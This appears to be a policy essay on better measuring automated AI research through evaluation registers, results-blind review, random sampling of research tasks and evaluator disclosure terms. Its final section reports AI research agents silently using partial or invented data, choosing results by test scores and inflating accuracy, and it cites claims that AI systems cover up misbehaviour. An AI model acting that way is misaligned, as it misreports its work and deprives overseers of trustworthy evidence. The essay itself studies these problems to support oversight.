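Two forecasters can correct the same benchmark trend for selection bias and still predict dates for automated AI research that are years apart, because nobody has measured how well AI does much of that research. Evaluators, funders and AI companies could narrow the disagreement by changing which tests they run and which results they publish.

### A public register of evaluations

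A register would list each evaluation before anyone runs it, with the model, tasks, settings, number of attempts and main score. Readers could then compare the list with what companies publish. If a company registers 40 tests and publishes 25 with an average score of 70%, the average over all 40 is between 44% and 81%, depending on the 15 missing scores. Without the register, outsiders would not know that those scores were missing.

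A government institute or a non-profit could host the register. Entries would take little work, since the software that launches a test could create most of them. But companies would need a reason to take part. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials that weren't registered in advance, and leaderboards and AI conferences could refuse scores from unregistered tests in the same way.

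Companies will not want competitors to read their plans for testing unreleased models, so they could instead register a cryptographic fingerprint of each plan, a short code that reveals nothing about the plan but no longer matches it if anyone edits it. A company could game this by registering ten plans and revealing only the one that worked, so the register has to show how many unrevealed plans each company has and when it must reveal them all. A company could also try a test privately and register it only after a good result. Benchmark owners can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and running the test themselves, because they then know how often each company has tried.

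### Accepting studies before anyone knows the results

In a *registered report*, a journal reviews a study's question and methods and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Some of that difference may arise because researchers use registered reports to test ideas they doubt, and many of the registered reports were replications.

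Medicine has similar evidence for registration alone. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcomes in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Other things also changed, such as the quality of the standard care that new treatments had to beat, but the drop is very large. Turner and colleagues' smaller comparison of antidepressants supports the same conclusion.

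In AI it is less obvious which results go unpublished, because both "AI can now do this" and "AI still can't do this" attract readers. Results-blind acceptance would help whichever kind is missing. It would also encourage research groups to build expensive tests, since they could spend a year on one knowing that a dull result would still be published. Reviewers would have to read each study twice, once as a plan and once as a finished paper, which is a modest amount of extra work.

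Speed is a bigger problem, because a model may be out of date by the time reviewers approve the plan. Instead of naming a model, the plan could give a rule for choosing one, such as the top scorer on a named index on the day the tests start. Researchers could still cheat by running a secret pilot and then submitting a plan for a result they already know. A rule that picks a model released after the plan is approved would make that much harder.

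### Drawing tasks from real research logs

Registration and results-blind acceptance mainly address unpublished results and don't ensure that the tests resemble AI research. The most direct way to ensure this is to sample the research itself. A company would use code changes, experiment records, planning documents and calendars to compile a complete list of its research work over, say, three months. An outside auditor would then draw tasks at random, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the hours people spent on it. For each task, the company would restore its code and data to their state before the work began, have an AI agent attempt the task, and have experts grade the result.

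*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal, that companies check randomly selected code changes, data analyses and training-run logs for defects. But AI has already produced those outputs, so they come from tasks that somebody thought AI could handle. OpenAI's success rates have the same limitation. To learn about the other tasks, the company has to sample from all its work, including tasks that nobody would normally delegate to AI, and give AI the tasks it draws.

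A sample of 200 tasks would measure a success rate near 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. If choosing research questions takes a quarter of the hours, about 50 of the tasks would involve it, enough for a standard error of 7 points on work that benchmarks barely cover. At two hours of expert review per task, grading would take 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person. Restoring old code and data might take longer than the grading.

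A company could leave work off the list or describe it in a way that suits AI. Auditors can limit this by having the company freeze the list first and then using a public random number, such as a lottery result, to make the draw. Interviews with a few researchers would show whether important work was missing. Some of it always will be, because ideas that researchers quickly drop leave no record. Even so, the random draw is the most valuable measure for forecasters, because it changes which kinds of task get tested.

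### Expert grading and whole projects

Benchmark owners could have experts grade a small random sample of outputs every time they test an important model. METR's outside contractors took about eight minutes to grade a small software fix, so grading 100 outputs at that rate would take about 13 hours. If the experts rejected 24 of 100 outputs that the automated grader had accepted, their acceptance rate on those outputs would be 24 points lower than the grader's, with a standard error of about 4 points.

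That is enough to detect a level gap but not a slope gap. The change in the gap between two models would have a standard error of 6 points, so a true widening of 10 points could easily be missed. With 400 outputs per model, or 53 hours of grading, the standard error falls to 3 points. The experts should not know which model wrote each output, and the sample should include some human work and some outputs from earlier years to show whether the graders are becoming stricter. Developers could train models to please the graders, for example by writing tidier documentation, so owners should change graders from time to time.

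Testing models on whole research projects needs a separate budget. Suppose a foundation or government funds tests on 20 unpublished projects a round. If each project needs $3,000 in model fees, the limit in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, and three days of expert review at $100 an hour, the total is $108,000 per model, plus GPU time. That is a lot for a university group but little for an AI company, so a levy on the companies could pay for the tests without giving any of them control.

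The projects have to change each round because the original papers are published. Evaluators can still measure a trend by running last year's model and the new one on the same new projects, but this doubles the cost and requires companies to keep old models available. With only 20 projects, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 points, so evaluators would detect large improvements but miss small ones. Funders should choose the projects at random from those that researchers offer, because otherwise somebody will be tempted to pick the ones that make a good story.

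### Fourteen proposed metrics

Forecasters need other evidence besides tests. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics and judged how feasible each would be and how sensitive the information is. Some metrics concern *oversight*, meaning how well people understand and control the research.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Needs company data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | High | Low | Not for released models |
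| AI compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Not for released models |
| Whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Not for released models |
| Fall in computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Partly |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Yes |
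| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Yes |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Defects in AI's research output | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Yes |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Yes |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Partly |
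| How computing power is divided between activities | Moderate to high | High | Partly |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Yes |
| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Yes |

Only benchmark scores and staff opinions have low sensitivity throughout, and forecasters already have plenty of both. AI's role in decisions such as which training run to launch would be much more informative about research judgement, but it is highly sensitive and hard to measure. If companies choose what to release, they will probably release more of the evidence that already dominates. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive metrics confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry.

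The metrics can mislead too. A company that fears regulation might understate how much it has automated, so Chan and colleagues want outsiders to check the figures. They also point out that automating a final bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics.

### Indicators from the CSET workshop

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 for researchers, forecasters and policy experts with very different expectations. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, sort the resulting indicators into three groups:

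- **Broad abilities:** completing long tasks, handling messy tasks, and learning new facts and skills on the fly.
- **Benchmarks for AI research:** a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership.
- **Signs inside companies:** spending, hiring, the tasks that people delegate, the tasks that research involves, the gap between internal and public models, the measured pace of research, and researchers' impressions.

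Outsiders can measure the first two groups on released models, but realistic tests of strategy would need a company's codebase and records of past experiments. The third group needs company data, although outsiders can see some signs, such as hiring. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs of the ladder, but *TasteVal* has since covered part of the third rung.

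The workshop's ratings are a small example of the selection problem. Toner and colleagues rate benchmarks for engineering and experiments as easy to collect, but these are not among the six indicators they consider especially valuable. Messy tasks are among the six, but are not rated as easy. Three others come from inside companies: the size and sophistication of delegated tasks, the pace of research, and researchers' impressions.

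New data may not settle the argument over how fast AI research will be automated. People who expect fast progress see each newly automated task as a step towards the rest, while people who expect slow progress think those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. More of the usual benchmark results would fit both views. Results from a random sample of research tasks would be harder to explain away, because the sample would include tasks that people who expect slow progress think will stay difficult.

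### What outside evaluators can publish

Until such samples exist, the terms on which evaluators see private evidence matter a lot. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. Each company could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own announcement.

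METR can also say when a company has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that METR had read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report. These terms also allowed METR to criticize the report, and it concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

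The right to mention redactions is valuable because it let Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn readers that Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence behind METR's acceleration estimate. But readers still can't tell whether that evidence would raise or lower their estimates. Few people inside METR can check the evidence either, because METR (2026) restricts the most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. This prevents leaks but also limits internal criticism.

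Stronger terms could fix some of this. The evaluator could have the right to say whether the redacted evidence points to faster progress, slower progress or neither, which would reveal almost nothing about methods. Before the work starts, both sides could agree on a few metrics that the evaluator will publish whatever the results. A second reviewer could read the full version and judge whether each redaction protects a trade secret. Redactions could also expire after a year or two, by which time most of the methods would be old.

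Companies may respond to stricter terms by giving evaluators less access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators. Companies can also refuse access. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. An evaluator who insists on stricter terms alone may lose the work to a more accommodating one. The terms would be easier to win if evaluators adopted them together or a law required them.

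### What laws and company policies require

The laws that Toner and colleagues reviewed do little to fill the gap. The researchers find that neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses on indicators of automated AI research. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state, but the public can't obtain them through records requests. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

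Company policies address automated research more directly, with thresholds for it at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the versions that Chan and colleagues summarised in March 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level, for example, if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. A company needs evidence to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, but the threshold does not require it to publish that evidence. None of these laws or thresholds requires a complete list of tests or a random sample of research tasks.

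New rules could lead companies to share less. Workshop participants with government experience said that companies were fairly willing to share information informally, and strict requirements might give lawyers more say over what gets disclosed. Participants disagreed about how much should be mandatory. It would be sensible to start by requiring registration, which takes little effort and reveals few secrets, and by letting auditors see the work-log samples in confidence and publish only success rates.

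### When AI agents run the evaluations

Companies increasingly use AI agents to run experiments, including evaluations of AI. This adds a new source of selection bias. Suppose an agent tests a model on 100 tasks and the model succeeds at 50. If the agent treats 20 of the failures as technical crashes and drops them, the success rate rises from 50% to 63%, even though no person decided to hide anything.

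In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out whole studies, from idea to finished paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training. In one experiment, each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets. In another, they secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so that a legitimate method could score only about 80% or 70%.

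In a third experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to report. They reversed the test scores of five candidates, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, at the end, so the reversal should not have changed the choice.

| Experiment | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
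|---|---|---|
| Choosing datasets | Took the first four on the list in 82% of runs | 47% of choices were from the easiest group when it saw the best previous scores, 18% when it did not |
| Wrong labels | Used part of the data or invented data in 2 of 20 runs, without saying so in the paper | Did so in 5 of 20 runs, sometimes without saying so; four runs reported accuracy of 97% or more |
| Choosing a result | Picked the worst candidate 10% of the time after the reversal, 1% before | 49% after, never before |

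The systems did not use the test data during training, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that they deliberately reported only flattering metrics. Agent Laboratory chose its datasets carelessly, not to improve its results. But selecting results by their test scores inflates the reported performance whatever the reason. Both systems are now old, but newer agents used repeated runs to improve their results in InnovationEval, which suggests that the problem persists.

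Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to find such problems in finished studies, half of which had one. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, and its detection rate for selective reporting of results rose from 32% to 67%. A paper contains the result the system chose, whereas a complete log also contains the other attempts, the data each one used and the order in which they happened.

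The checker still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound studies. If 10 studies in 100 had a problem, it would catch about 8 of them and flag 27 sound ones, so a person would have to look at about 35 studies to find the 8. That is much less work than reading all 100, but it would still need funding.

Logs help only if they are complete. An agent that writes its own log can leave failed runs out of it, just as it can leave them out of the paper, so the computers that run the experiments should automatically record every job where the agent can't edit the record. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat such monitoring tools as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A public register could then require every score to be listed with the number of jobs started, so a reader who saw that a result was based on 80 of 100 jobs would know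 to ask about the other 20.
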